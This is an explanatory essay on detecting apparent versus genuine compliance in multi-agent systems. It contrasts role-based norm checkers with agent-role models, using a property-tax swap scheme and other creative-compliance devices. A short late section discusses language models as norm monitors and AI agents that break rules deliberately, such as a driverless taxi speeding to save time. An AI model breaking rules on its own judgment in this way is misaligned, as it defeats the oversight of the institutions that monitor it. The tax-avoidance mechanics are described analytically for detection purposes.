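# Telling apparent from genuine compliance in multi-agent systems: role-based checking and agent-role models

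## How behaviour can satisfy the rules on record and still break them

A multi-agent system is a collection of independent actors, people or computer programs, that act in a shared environment. None of them controls the rest or can see the whole system. Examples include a housing market and an online marketplace where programs trade for their owners. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013) note in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* that open multi-agent systems typically require participants to comply with system-level rules, or norms, and may punish those who do not. To punish them, someone must be able to tell who complied. Often that person has little more than paperwork to go on, and people who know what the paperwork must show can arrange their affairs to match.

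A norm obliges, forbids or permits something to someone under stated conditions. For example, whoever sells a house must declare the price. Many norms attach to a role, such as buyer or seller, rather than to a named person, and anyone who takes on the role takes on its duties. Roles exist within institutions, such as property law or a market with rules of entry. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, treat institutions as mechanisms of coordination that work through symbols and attach rewards and punishments to conduct. A signature on a deed, for instance, transfers a house only because an institution gives it that effect.

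A monitoring agent, or monitor, must decide from records of what others have done whether they kept the norms. A tax office is the standard example. The record is whatever reaches the monitor, such as declarations, receipts and log entries. An identity is a participant as it appears in that record, which may be a named person, a company or an account. Identities and interests need not match one to one. One investor can trade through three companies, and a father and his married daughter can appear unrelated on a land register.

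A monitor can use such a record in two ways. It can check each identity against the norms of its role, or it can match the record against agent-role models, which describe a whole scheme and the identities spread across it. *Diagnosis of multi-agent systems and its application to public administration* (Boer and van Engers, 2011) proposes the second method for public bodies that observe only part of what goes on. The case for the second method rests on conduct that passes every role-based check, and the paper's example comes from property tax.

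### Two properties and one tax

In *Reading Agendas Between the Lines, an exercise*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers take the position of a tax office in a deliberately simplified property market. Owners buy and sell houses of two types, A and B. Each sale carries a transfer tax of 6% of the sale price, which buyer and seller both nominally bear, though they settle between themselves who pays what. The tax office sees sale declarations and tax receipts, but not valuations, bank statements or letters between the parties.

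X owns a property of type A and Y owns one of type B. Each property is worth €10 million, and each owner wants the other's. At full price, the tax would be €600,000 on each sale, or €1.2 million in total. Instead, they sell the properties to each other at a nominal price of €5 million each. The tax on each sale falls to €300,000, so the tax office collects €600,000 in total, half the full-price amount. These arrangements are called swap schemes.

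The low price costs the parties nothing because their payments cancel. If both declarations state a price *p*, X pays *p* for one property and receives *p* for the other, and each party ends up with a property worth €10 million whatever *p* is. Only the tax depends on *p*. It is 0.06*p* on each sale and 0.12*p* on the pair, so both parties want *p* to be low. By contrast, an owner who sells a €10 million house for €5 million and buys nothing in return gives up €5 million to reduce the tax by €300,000. Her own interest keeps the price near the house's worth, and a tax office can rely on that without having seen the house.

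Lawyers and economists call this expectation the arm's length principle. The parties to a sale are expected to act independently, each in its own interest. A swap scheme undermines this because people who should be bargaining against each other are cooperating. Sileno and colleagues add that the same pattern is harmless on a small scale. No one objects if someone buys a guitar cheaply from a friend's father and in return arranges for the friend to buy their own brother's motorcycle cheaply. The property swap differs because a tax office has a stake in the price.

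### Three ways of failing to pay

Sileno and colleagues distinguish three failures in the payment of the tax. The parties may pay nothing, pay an amount that does not match the price they declared, or pay exactly 6% of the declared price when the tax office could reasonably have expected a different sum from the sale of that property.

Suppose the property is worth €10 million in every case. If the parties declare €10 million and pay nothing, the tax office has a declaration but no receipt. If they declare €10 million and pay €300,000, they have paid 3% where the norm requires 6%, and a clerk can find the fault by comparing the two documents. If they declare €5 million and pay €300,000, the documents agree, because the payment is 6% of the declared value. The tax office loses €300,000 in both of the last two cases, but a clerk can detect the loss from the documents only when the declaration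 is honest.

So only the third failure looks compliant, and exposing it requires knowing what the property is worth, which is in neither document. In the slides for their workshop talk, *Reading Agendas between the lines an exercise* (2016), the three researchers call non-payment and miscalculation "syntaxic" failures because they are visible in the form of the record. They call the third "semantic": the parties pay "the correct but not the right amount". Rules that compare one document with another can deal with the syntaxic failures, but the semantic one requires some knowledge of how prices behave in that market.

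Some legislators have responded by changing what the tax is charged on. In the Netherlands, transfer tax is based on the value of the property, which counts as at least what the buyer gives for it, according to a 2017 decree in the official gazette, the Staatscourant. Britain has a similar rule for exchanges involving a major interest in land. The amount chargeable on each acquisition is the greater of the market value and the ordinary consideration, according to *SDLTM04020*, a page of the internal manual of HMRC, the British tax authority. The British rules were introduced to stop people using exchanges to avoid tax. If the simplified market had such a rule, X and Y would owe €600,000 on each sale, and their €300,000 receipts would clearly be underpayments.

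A better norm would settle what X and Y owe, but the declarations would still read €5 million, so the record would not show the shortfall. The tax office would still have to discover that the properties were worth twice the declared amount. In a dispute it may also have to prove it, as the Dutch appeal court Gerechtshof Arnhem (2008) held in a case about business premises that a taxpayer had bought from a management company.

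### Where the appearance of compliance comes from

Behaviour can appear compliant because the record of it is false. For example, a buyer might pay €10 million for a house, half through the bank and half in cash, while the deed states a price of €5 million. The tax receipt then matches the false price. The norm clearly requires the parties to declare the price they paid, but they declared a different one. The monitor lacks only the evidence, which a bank statement or a witness would supply.

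The swap can work even when every record is true. If €5 million really does pass in each direction, both declarations are accurate, and the 6% rule does not set the asking price. Each owner was free to make their own sale, but the two sales together cause the damage. Boer and Sileno make the general point about computer security. Secure operating systems commonly list which operations each user may perform on each file or device, and they check each operation against the list. An action that is allowed by itself can still lead to an unauthorised result when combined with other actions, by the same user or by others, and a check on one action at a time cannot detect this. Their example is a denial-of-service attack that exploits trusted applications, in which a server is allowed to receive each request but the flood of requests puts it out of action.

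McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, drew on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators to describe what she calls creative compliance, which means complying with the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it. In one case, which followed a British proposal to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the VAT and claimed it back, as a commercial enterprise could. It then sold the hot water to the institution, and water carried no VAT. Every transaction took place and nobody had to lie about any of them, but together they cancelled a tax that Parliament meant such consumers to pay.

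The letter of a rule is what its words require, and its purpose is what the people who made it wanted to achieve. *The distinction between tax evasion and tax avoidance is essential* (Tax Research UK, 2020) quotes HMRC's use of this contrast to define tax avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law" to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. Tax Research UK adds that a person who claims a relief in the way the government prescribed also pays less tax, but is not avoiding it. For a monitor, a small tax bill is therefore weak evidence of avoidance by itself, because Parliament may have intended the reduction.

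Sileno and colleagues call their swap a fraud. McBarnet gives reasons to hesitate over that word when the acts are real and the declarations true. On her account, the legality of a creative device is unsettled until a court rules on it, and many devices succeed because no one contests them. Even a scheme that loses in court may escape the label of fraud, because its users applied the law, however perversely, instead of ignoring it. A monitor that detects a swap has therefore found something that defeats the tax, but not necessarily a crime.

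Separate identities can also make behaviour appear compliant, and they can be combined with either of the other sources of this appearance. Suppose that X is a family and Y is a firm. The father sells property A to the firm's director, and one of the firm's employees sells property B to the daughter. The record contains two sales and four different names, so a clerk looking for two people who sold to each other would find none. The diagram accompanying the original example has the same structure, with a seller and a buyer grouped under X and another seller and buyer under Y. A family, an employer or anything else that suggests a shared interest may link the members of each group.

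Tax officials see everyday forms of this device. HMRC's *Stamp Duty Land Tax Manual* describes a husband who buys a house while his wife buys its gardens. Two smaller purchases can be taxed at a lower rate than one large one, so HMRC treats the purchases as linked and sets the rate by the sum of the two prices. The public guidance, *Stamp Duty Land Tax*, warns that officials may treat people connected to a buyer or seller as the same buyer or seller. The norm itself therefore requires the monitor to check for connections between the named parties.

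McBarnet describes the "orphan subsidiary", which British groups used widely in the 1980s to keep debts and losses out of their accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries in its accounts, and the Companies Act 1985 counted company B as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. So A would take half the shares and its bank the other half, and each would appoint half the directors, but A's directors had two votes for every one held by the bank's. B therefore met neither test for a subsidiary, even though A controlled all of B's decisions.

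### What a monitor can mean by genuine compliance

A monitor cannot use sincerity to define genuine compliance, because it cannot observe sincerity directly. Sileno and colleagues quote Chief Justice Brian, who remarked in 1478 that "the devil himself knows not the thought of man", and a tax office can see hardly any further into a company or a computer program. A monitor can explain conduct by beliefs, desires and intentions, as people do, but it has to infer these from what it observes.

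A more workable definition is that compliance is genuine if the monitor would still accept the conduct after learning everything that was done and on whose behalf. This doesn't require sincerity. McBarnet sorts responses to a tax bill into four: people may comply willingly, comply while complaining, break the rule outright, or comply creatively. Someone who complains but pays in full passes the test, even though she dislikes the rule, because the tax office has no objection to what she did. A taxpayer who claims a relief as the government intended also passes. X and Y fail, because their position depends on the tax office not knowing what the properties are worth or that each sale was made in return for the other.

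This definition still needs a standard for accepting or rejecting what the monitor learns, and people do not always agree on a rule's purpose. Picciotto, in *Constructing Compliance*, objects that to speak of keeping the letter of a rule while avoiding its spirit assumes that everyone involved agrees on what the rule requires. When they disagree, a taxpayer can honestly believe he has complied while the tax office considers him an avoider. The objection applies less to the swap, where the parties chose a price for its tax effect, than to a deduction whose scope two reasonable people read differently.

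Sileno and colleagues go further and observe that whether behaviour counts as compliant depends on the position of whoever is judging it. In a world of liars, they write, truth-tellers would be the ones who fail to follow the social practice. Similarly, in the swap, if Y declared €10 million, he would satisfy the tax office but break his understanding with X.

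## Checking each participant against the norms of its role

Role-based normative checking compares the conduct of every identity in the record only with the norms that an institution attaches to its roles. The check does not include what X and Y have promised each other. X is the seller in one declaration and the buyer in the other, and each time the tax office checks only whether X did what that role requires.

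In their 2018 survey *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith define norm monitoring as checking whether an individual follows the norms. The monitor needs the norms and a trace of observed events. It does not need to know how the participants work internally, so a marketplace can use the method on programs written by strangers. The three authors add that most designs for norm-governed multi-agent systems assume such a monitor exists, but few include a working one.

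### From a role to a verdict

The process begins when an identity takes on a role, for example by signing a deed as buyer or registering a program as a seller. In *Enacting and Deacting Roles in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2005) call this enacting a role and call leaving it deacting. Most of a role's norms create no obligation until some event triggers them. A buyer, for instance, owes no transfer tax before a sale.

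Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, write an obligation as O(π, τ, δ). The trigger τ is the condition that brings the obligation into force. The requirement π is what the bearer must bring about, and the deadline δ is the condition that ends the time for doing so. They evaluate the obligation over a sequence of states *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ, in which each state lists what holds after one more event. For a house sold at a declared price *p*, the transfer tax would look like this:

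- τ: the tax office holds a declaration of this sale at price *p*.
- π: the tax office has received 0.06*p* for this sale.
- δ: the time allowed for payment has run out.

This is an achievement obligation, which means that the bearer has to meet the requirement only once. A trace satisfies it if, for every state *L*ᵢ in which τ holds, π holds in some state *L*ⱼ at the same point or later, and δ does not hold in any state from *L*ᵢ up to the one before *L*ⱼ. Otherwise, the trace violates it. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues also treat the last state of every trace as a deadline, so that every obligation is decided. This suits a closed file, but in a file that is still open, a tax that nobody has paid yet is only pending.

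Prohibitions need a different test, because a single lapse breaks them. Formally, they correspond to maintenance obligations, whose requirements must hold in every state from the trigger to the deadline. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, gives an example from the Australian telecommunications code. While a customer's complaint about a bill is unresolved and under investigation, the supplier may not take credit management action over the disputed amount. A single demand for that amount during the investigation violates the obligation.

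Governatori (2013), in *Business Process Compliance*, classifies obligations by how they behave over a trace, and two distinctions in this line of work matter for taxes. Some obligations remain in force after they are violated. A taxpayer who misses the deadline still owes the money, and usually a penalty as well. Lawmakers can also provide for compensation, a further obligation that makes amends for violating the first. A trace is "weakly compliant" if the violator has compensated for every violation in it, so the checker can tell a late payer who has settled the penalty from one who has not.

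Regorous, the compliance checker that Governatori describes, puts these definitions to work in a loop:

1. It adds the effects of the next event to the current state, and new facts replace any old ones that they contradict.
2. A rule engine works out which obligations come into force in that state.
3. The program adds these to the obligations still open from earlier events.
4. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and after a violation it looks for compensation.

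Each rule in the engine consists of conditions and an effect, and a role is one of the conditions. In one of Governatori's examples, if something is a restaurant and has permission to sell alcohol, it must display its licence, and if it doesn't, it must pay a fine. A rule with the same structure can express tax law, with a buyer in place of the restaurant and a payment in place of the licence.

### Where the check takes place

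A marketplace can run this kind of check before it admits a program. *Type Checking for Protocol Role Enactments via Commitments* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which a program must declare its behaviours when it tries to take on a role. The system admits the program only if, for every commitment that the role may owe to others, some combination of the declared behaviours can fulfil it. This keeps out a seller that has no means of delivering goods. Baldoni and colleagues state that a program able to honour a commitment may still choose to break it, so the marketplace must also monitor programs after admitting them. The check would not have stopped X and Y either, because they were able to pay 6% of any price.

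Governatori's method was made for a firm that wants to obey the law and is designing its own procedures. Regorous generates every way a planned procedure could run and checks each one before the firm puts the procedure into operation. The firm supplies the description of the procedure and has every reason to describe it honestly. A tax office has no plan of what X and Y mean to do. But Governatori points out that the same algorithm can also replay a log of past events, which is the use that matters to an outside monitor.

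When a system involves many firms instead of one, more than one set of rules applies. In *Organizational Compliance* (Jiang, 2015), a dairy exporter answers to customs for its export declaration, a health agency for its certificates, an agriculture agency for further information and a tax agency for VAT. These demands may conflict, and the participants have their own interests. Jiang cites VAT and excise fraud in the European Union, worth tens of billions of euros a year, as evidence that participants do not always follow the regulations. Her framework links norms into "Norm Nets" and translates them into coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens carrying data move from place to place as events occur. She applies it to customs declarations and food imports, among other cases.

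Norm Nets contain two kinds of norm. Regulative norms specify what someone must or may not do. Constitutive norms make one thing count as another within an institution. For example, a signed form may count as a customs declaration. Constitutive norms let the method cover more than a list of duties could, because an institution can use them to redefine who the parties are.

### The checker and the swap

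Suppose again that a house is worth €10 million and that the tax office checks its file against the 6% obligation. The check gives the following verdicts for the three ways of failing to pay.

| Declared price | Tax received | Tax the norm requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | nothing | €600,000 | violated |
| €10 million | €300,000 | €600,000 | violated |
| €5 million | €300,000 | €300,000 | satisfied |

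The tax office reaches the first two verdicts at different times. A missing payment leaves no record in the file, so the office needs a timer that alerts it when the deadline passes. For an underpayment, the office can compare the amount paid with the amount due as soon as the receipt comes in, although strictly the obligation stays open until the deadline because the parties could still send the other €300,000.

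The third row is one half of the swap. The checker handled it correctly, because the obligation refers only to the declared price of the house, and a payment of 6% satisfies it whatever that price is. If X and Y had each declared €100, a payment of €6 on each sale would also have passed.

Checking both sales together doesn't help. On Governatori's definition, a trace complies with a set of norms if it violates none of them. The sale of property A satisfies its obligation and the sale of property B satisfies its own, so the whole file complies. If damage arises only from the combination of two lawful acts, the checker can report it only if some norm mentions both acts or makes at least one of them unlawful on its own. The result is the same with the father, the daughter, the director and the employee in the four positions, except that there are four clean records instead of two.

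### What the method does well

A tax office should still use the method, because the first two failures matter too. When the checker reports one of them, an official can write to the taxpayer, name the rule and the missing payment, and ask for the money. The taxpayer can respond with a receipt. Regorous reports the trace, task, rule and obligation involved in each fault, so any dispute can focus on those specifics.

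Governatori tested Regorous in 2012 on the section of the telecommunications code that governs complaints, which has about 100 clauses and uses about 120 defined terms. Translating it by hand produced 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms used in the others. The rules contain 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 7 prohibitions. An industry partner had no formal description of its procedures, so it helped to draw one up. Regorous then found several places where existing practice broke the new code. The partner already knew about some of them. Others were new to its analysts, who accepted them as genuine faults.

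The largest of the final six procedures had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and the program took about 40 seconds to check it on a laptop. The other five took seconds. Most of the work was in turning legal prose into rules and describing what each task does. Governatori doesn't report how many violations the program missed, but the test supports the claim that such a checker can find real breaches of written rules. Because the partner was cooperating, the test provides little evidence about how the checker would handle people who arrange their activities to get around the rules.

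Checking a finished record is even easier than checking a design. A design can branch, and twelve two-way choices in a row allow 4,096 different runs. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that checking whether every run satisfies an obligation is coNP-complete, even for a single obligation that is always in force, if its requirement can be a compound formula. No known method for problems in this class is fast on every large case. A tax office, however, only has to examine the one run that actually happened. It can go through the record once, checking each obligation as it goes, and this takes so little computation that the office can do it for every sale in the country.

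Identifying who violated a norm does not always establish who is at fault. Buyer and seller are both responsible for the transfer tax, so if it goes unpaid, the checker can identify both as violators, but not which of them broke their private agreement about who pays. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith list the assignment of blame among the field's open problems, since the agent that violates a norm may not be the guilty party. An employee who signs a false declaration on her employer's instructions is a clear example.

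### Would better norms have caught the swap?

A defender of role-based checking can blame the legislature rather than the method, since the checker correctly tested the sales against a norm that taxes whatever price the parties declare. If the state wants to tax what houses are worth, it should write that into the norm, and the checker will enforce it. This is a good argument, and some tax laws have moved in this direction. Its strength depends on what each new norm requires the monitor to know.

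The first example is a norm that prices must be at arm's length. It might require the declared price *p* to be no lower than the value of the house, *V*, less some tolerance, because honest sellers and honest valuers differ. If *V* is €10 million and the tolerance is 20%, any price below €8 million is a violation. X's sale at €5 million now fails, and so does Y's. The checker can still check each sale separately, and it needs no notion of a scheme.

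This repairs most of the damage, but X and Y can adapt. They can declare €8 million each and pay €960,000 in total, instead of the €1.2 million due at full prices. With a tolerance of *t*, swapping two properties worth *V* each still saves 0.12*tV*, which here comes to €240,000. A tighter tolerance shrinks the saving but also catches more honest sellers who misjudged the market or needed the money quickly. The checker would give those sellers the same verdict as X and Y, since its only evidence is the low price.

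Checking the norm also requires *V*, which is not in the file. A state that keeps a reliable, current valuation of every house can supply it, and there the defence deals with this particular swap almost completely. Elsewhere, somebody has to estimate *V* for each sale, which makes the check more laborious and at most as reliable as the estimate.

A second repair is to address norms to groups. Under a constitutive norm, purchases and sales by family members could count as acts of the family, and those by staff on a firm's behalf as acts of the firm. The four names in the disguised swap would then be reduced to two, and the file would show that X sold a house to Y and Y sold one to X. This looks much more suspicious than two unconnected sales. But the two groups have still paid 6% of what they declared, so the checker will not flag the swap until the legislature adds a norm about reciprocal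 sales, such as the British rule that taxes certain exchanges on at least market value.

Checking a group norm also requires a list of groups. If the law lists the ties that count, such as marriage or majority ownership, the tax office can look some of them up, but people can also read the law and use a tie it omits. The orphan subsidiary worked this way, with a half share where the statute required more than half. If the law doesn't specify the ties, the monitor has to find the groups itself. Twenty identities can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more, and hardly any will share an interest.

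The survey by Dastani and colleagues gives an idea of how far the field was from this in 2018. They define monitoring in terms of an individual who does or does not adhere to norms. They list norms under which something is owed to a group, especially where the act takes cooperation, as a topic for future work. Norms that a group owes to the state, and breaks through the combined conduct of members who each behave correctly, are a harder problem still.

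The broadest repair is a general anti-abuse rule, which does not depend on foreseeing particular schemes. Article 6 of the European Union's 2016 Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive is an example. When a member state calculates a company's tax, it must ignore any arrangement, including one with several steps, that is not genuine and that has as one of its main purposes a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality. The directive covers only corporate tax, but a country could adopt a rule in the same terms for a transfer tax on houses.

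Such a rule would work well against the swap because it treats the two sales as one arrangement, so it no longer matters that each is lawful alone. X and Y could justify the exchange by saying that each wanted the other's house, but that wouldn't explain the price of €5 million. The tax office could disregard the price and calculate the tax on €10 million. The €300,000 receipts would then show ordinary underpayments of the second kind, which the checker can handle.

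But the rule fits poorly into a checker of this kind, because Article 6 tells the state to disregard certain arrangements and requires nothing of buyers that they could fail to do. To write it as O(π, τ, δ), the tax office would need a trigger such as "these two sales belong to one arrangement whose main purpose is a tax advantage". No declaration or receipt makes that true, so somebody has to infer it from the evidence and then enter the conclusion in the file as if it were an event.

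Any other method, including an agent-role model, would also lack information about the value of the houses and the purpose of the parties. The remaining difficulty is finding the swap. A market with 10,000 sales a year has almost 50 million pairs of sales, and an investigator can't tell from a rule against abusive arrangements which pairs to compare. To use the rule, the investigator needs some prior idea of how a swap works, who takes part in it and what traces it leaves.

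Better norms can make some hidden failures visible to the tax office, provided it can obtain the missing fact for each sale. They also give the office the legal power to act on a scheme once it has found one. The office still has to find the scheme, and a defender who writes a description of the scheme into a norm's trigger is in effect using the rival method.

### Language models, and what a breach leaves open

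Vague norms are also difficult to check formally. The telecommunications code requires suppliers to show "fairness, courtesy, objectivity and efficiency" when they handle complaints. Regorous can treat "fair" as a label attached to a task, but a person has to decide whether the task deserves the label. A large language model could read the correspondence and make that judgement instead. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, cite recent work by He and colleagues on whether such models can detect norm violations, which they consider promising for institutions that must monitor AI agents.

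Having a model read the file helps less with the swap than one might hope, because the correct answer to whether the parties paid 6% of the declared price is still yes. The model might flag €5 million as low for such a house, but it would be using knowledge of the market that neither the norm nor the file contains. The tax office would want to know how often such flags are right before it sent anyone a bill.

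Slavkovik and colleagues have a different complaint, that a list of violations is not enough for accountability. People and programs sometimes break norms deliberately, and for very different reasons. In two of their examples, one driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time, and another speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency. A checker would report the same breach in both cases, but Slavkovik and colleagues want the institution to punish the first and excuse the second.

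They distinguish four types of intentional violation. Direct disobedience, like that of the first taxi, leads to a sanction and perhaps to better monitoring. A justified exception leads to a waiver. Civil disobedience, in which someone openly breaks a rule to get it changed, leads to a sanction and a record entry that signals a need for reform. "Trolling", in which someone breaks a rule for show and wants the punishment, leads to a sanction but no such entry. Unintentional violations form a separate class.

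Slavkovik and colleagues propose an architecture but ran no experiment, on the grounds that they would have learned no more from a toy system than from analysis. They acknowledge that they implicitly assume the institution is infallible. Still, the design is precise enough to show how it would treat X and Y. For each event, the first stage computes the obligations that apply and then the subset that the participant has breached. Each of the two sales creates an obligation to pay €300,000, and in each case the money has arrived. The set of breaches is empty, so the system labels the event "Obedient" and closes the case.

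The architecture includes a stage that looks for missing or inconsistent information, but an event reaches it only after the first stage has found a breach, so no step in the procedure would prompt a tax office to look for the second sale. If new evidence turns up later, the institution can change the label and must record the change. A tax office that happened to learn about the second sale could therefore reopen the file on the first, but it would still need a norm that the two sales together had broken.

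## Agent-role models: a script, a topology and several identities

A tax office that wants to look for the second half of a swap needs a description of a swap, and an agent-role model supplies one. The model consists of a script, which sets out which acts follow from which intentions and conditions, and a topology, which sets out the connections between positions. On their slides, Sileno and colleagues define an agent-role as a "coordination of roles (script + topology)". For example, someone who sells their own house cheaply in order to buy somebody else's cheaply is playing a single agent-role that combines the roles of seller and buyer.

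### What a legal role leaves out

The legal definition of a sale includes a buyer, a seller, an offer, an acceptance, and duties to pay and deliver. Sileno, Boer and Van Engers point out in *The Institutional Stance in Agent-based Simulations* that it leaves open when a buyer will find an offer acceptable and what either party will do if the other defaults. Anyone who knows the market has expectations about both, based on prototypes of normal buyers and sellers and of those who cheat.

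Sileno, Boer and van Engers borrow a comparison with chess in *Towards a Representational Model of Social Affordances from an Institutional Perspective*. The rules fix the legal moves, but regular players also follow many tactical rules that they learned from earlier games. A role resembles the rules of chess, and an agent-role resembles a way of playing. Two players who have agreed on a draw beforehand make only legal moves, so an arbiter who knows only the rules has no reason to object.

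In this model, an agent-role consists of abilities, susceptibilities (the events that the agent reacts to), goals, plans and beliefs. An observer can see abilities and susceptibilities in the messages that the agent exchanges with others, but has to ascribe goals, plans and beliefs to the agent. For example, a tax office can see that X sold a house, but it has to ascribe to X the goal of saving tax and the plan of selling low in order to buy low.

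The additions matter because the duties of a buyer and a seller don't specify why anyone buys or sells. In *Commitments, Expectations, Affordances and Susceptibilities*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers give the example of a sale that seems normal but hides money laundering. They conclude that roles need an explicit link between a person's motives and the legal side of her actions.

An agent-role doesn't deliberate. It follows a script of decisions that somebody has already made, so the same conditions always lead to the same act. Real people are less predictable, but Boer and Sileno justify describing them this way with an argument from the economist Ronald Heiner, that people facing problems far beyond their competence do better over time by following simple rules than by searching for the best choice. Tax schemes fit this argument well. Few owners could devise one, but many could copy one that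 worked for a colleague, and a tax office can describe copied schemes in advance. The argument is weaker for a rich taxpayer with an inventive adviser.

### Minds and bodies

Most work on diagnosing multi-agent systems assumes that each person or program has its own intentions, which explain what it does. Sileno and colleagues call this assumption "one body, one mind" and drop it. They allow one body to have several minds and several bodies to share one.

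Suppose a footballer agrees with a gambler to lose a match. The footballer misses a penalty and the gambler places a bet. Neither act makes much sense alone, but a plan involving both people explains them. Sileno and colleagues call this "one mind, many bodies" and place a single intention behind the identities an observer can see.

The reverse case is "one body, many minds", in which a person mixes acts that serve one strategy with acts that serve unrelated aims. The firm's director may buy property A as his part in a swap and, in the same week, buy a flat for his son at the full price. If the tax office treats him as a single source of intentions, it has to either fit the flat into the scheme or let it count in his favour. An agent-role model covers only the acts that belong to the scheme, so it excludes the purchase of the flat.

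Sileno and colleagues treat identity mostly as an attribute for assigning responsibility, such as determining whom the tax office should bill. A group that acts together can play a single agent-role, with a different identity at each point where it communicates with outsiders.

### The parts of a script

Programmers of artificial agents often describe them by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Boer and Sileno find this incomplete because it omits what an agent is able to do and what it notices. They use four positions an agent takes towards its environment and match each with a position a person can hold in law. The table adds X's side of the swap as an illustration.

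| Position | Meaning | In the swap | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | What the agent wants | X wants property B and a small tax bill | Duty: what a person must do for another |
| Expectation | What the agent believes about the world, now or under certain conditions | Y will sell for €5 million if X does | Claim: what a person can demand of another |
| Affordance | What the agent perceives it can do | X can agree to any price he likes | Power: the ability to change legal relations by an act |
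| Susceptibility | What the agent is disposed to react to | X signs when Y is ready to sign | Liability: being subject to another person's power |

The legal positions come from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who arranged them in pairs. If X has a duty to pay the transfer tax, the tax office has a claim to it. If X makes an offer, Y gains the power to bind X by accepting, and X has the matching liability. Sileno and colleagues separate the two kinds of position by who controls them. X can give up his wish to own property B, but he can't cancel his duty to pay the tax, though he can ignore it.

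Together, the positions determine whether an agent acts. It acts when it wants something it believes is not yet the case and perceives a way to bring it about, but a stronger commitment can block the act. For example, X could sell property A to a stranger for €10 million, but then he would have nothing to exchange with Y.

Each position also has a negative form, which Sileno and colleagues illustrate with Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens without following them to his death. The ropes that bound him to the mast gave him a negative affordance, a means of preventing something. His sailors had a negative susceptibility to his orders, because whenever he told them to untie him, they took care not to. They had no susceptibility to the Sirens, because they had wax in their ears.

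The script for a swap needs such negative positions. If an outsider offers €9 million for property A, an ordinary seller who already has a bid of €5 million will accept the higher offer, while X must refuse it. The two scripts differ at that point, even though a tax office's files do not record refused offers.

Sileno and colleagues also apply the idea of affordance to whole agent-roles, to explain why people take up some schemes and not others. If the police always caught bank robbers and returned the money, nobody would see an opportunity in robbing banks. Murder would still offer an opportunity, because the state cannot undo a death. Repair therefore removes the opportunity for a scheme, while a penalty only makes it less attractive. If a tax office reliably recalculated the tax on every swap at full value, X and Y would gain nothing by declaring €5 million, even without a fine.

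### The topology of the swap

The four people in the disguised swap can be placed at the corners of a square. The father, who sells property A, is at the top left, and the firm's director, who buys it, is at the top right. The employee, who sells property B, is below the director, and the daughter, who buys it, is below the father.

The horizontal sides of the square represent the two sales. In each sale, a house passes one way and €5 million the other. A line also runs from each sale to the tax office, representing the transfer of a declaration and €300,000. A role-based checker tests only these sales.

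The vertical sides are the coordination inside each grouping. The left side joins father and daughter into X, and the right side joins director and employee into Y. Sileno and colleagues call this the internal topology of the agent-roles. Without it, half the people in the scheme are making terrible bargains:

- The father gives up a house worth €10 million for €5 million and loses €5 million.
- The daughter pays €5 million for a house worth €10 million and gains €5 million.
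- The employee loses €5 million in the same way as the father.
- The director gains €5 million in the same way as the daughter.

The losses disappear only when somebody adds up the results within X and within Y. Something must therefore make the father care about his daughter's gain, and a family tie is enough. No such tie is needed if X is one man who sells property A and buys property B. The left side of the square then shrinks to a point, but the model stays the same. A tax office can use the same description for swaps between two owners and swaps between a family and a firm.

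The coordination between X and Y, or external topology, can be much looser. They have to agree on a low price and keep to it, but they need no lasting common interest. Two estate agencies could arrange a swap once and never deal with each other again. Bribery is similar, since the briber and the person bribed typically have no tie beyond the bargain.

A loose agreement is risky because if the father sells first and the employee then refuses to sell, X has lost €5 million. Each side therefore has to watch the other and time its own act, and Sileno and colleagues include this monitoring and timing in the agent-role.

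They class vote-buying as a swap too. Politicians lawfully promise things to groups of voters all the time. Vote-buying differs only in having one more connection, which lets the candidate check how an individual voted, for example through a photograph taken inside the polling booth.

Other schemes connect their participants differently. In a cartel, one agent-role directs several sellers who are supposed to compete, so a buyer who switches sellers finds the same price. When people share films or music illegally, every consumer also becomes a provider, so the two sides of the market merge. A drawing of who is connected to whom would distinguish these arrangements much better than a list of each participant's duties.

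### From a story to a script

In *From Inter-agent to Intra-agent Representations* (2014), Sileno, Boer and Van Engers show how to build an agent-role model from a story, such as a court record or a legal expert's account of a case. Their example is a simple sale in which a seller offers a good for a certain sum, a buyer accepts and pays, and the seller delivers.

The modeller first writes down who sends each message to whom. The story contains four messages, two in each direction. Payment and delivery are also physical events, and money can go missing, so the modeller adds an actor called the "world", which takes the payment from the buyer and passes it to the seller. An offer must come before its acceptance. Although the telling suggests an order for payment and delivery too, the story doesn't require the buyer to pay before the seller delivers, so the model leaves those two acts unordered.

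The modeller then adds intentions and conditions, using common sense, experts or the narrator to work out what must have been true for these messages to occur. The seller meant to sell and the buyer meant to buy. The buyer found the offer acceptable and had the money, and the seller had the good. The modeller also restores an act that the story left out, the buyer's evaluation of the offer before accepting it.

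At this stage Sileno and colleagues separate what an actor thinks he can do from what he can actually do. A buyer may believe that his account holds enough money and learn from his bank that it does not. He may also believe that he is buying something when a fake seller plans to keep the money and deliver nothing. In both cases the buyer follows an honest buyer's script, so his script does not explain why the sale fails.

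The restored act of evaluation helps detect schemes. Sileno and colleagues remark in a footnote that a buyer who accepts without evaluating suggests a combine, in which he accepts mechanically to advance the interests of someone else in his network. The daughter in the disguised swap has no reason to inspect property B or haggle over it, because her family settled the matter when it agreed to sell property A.

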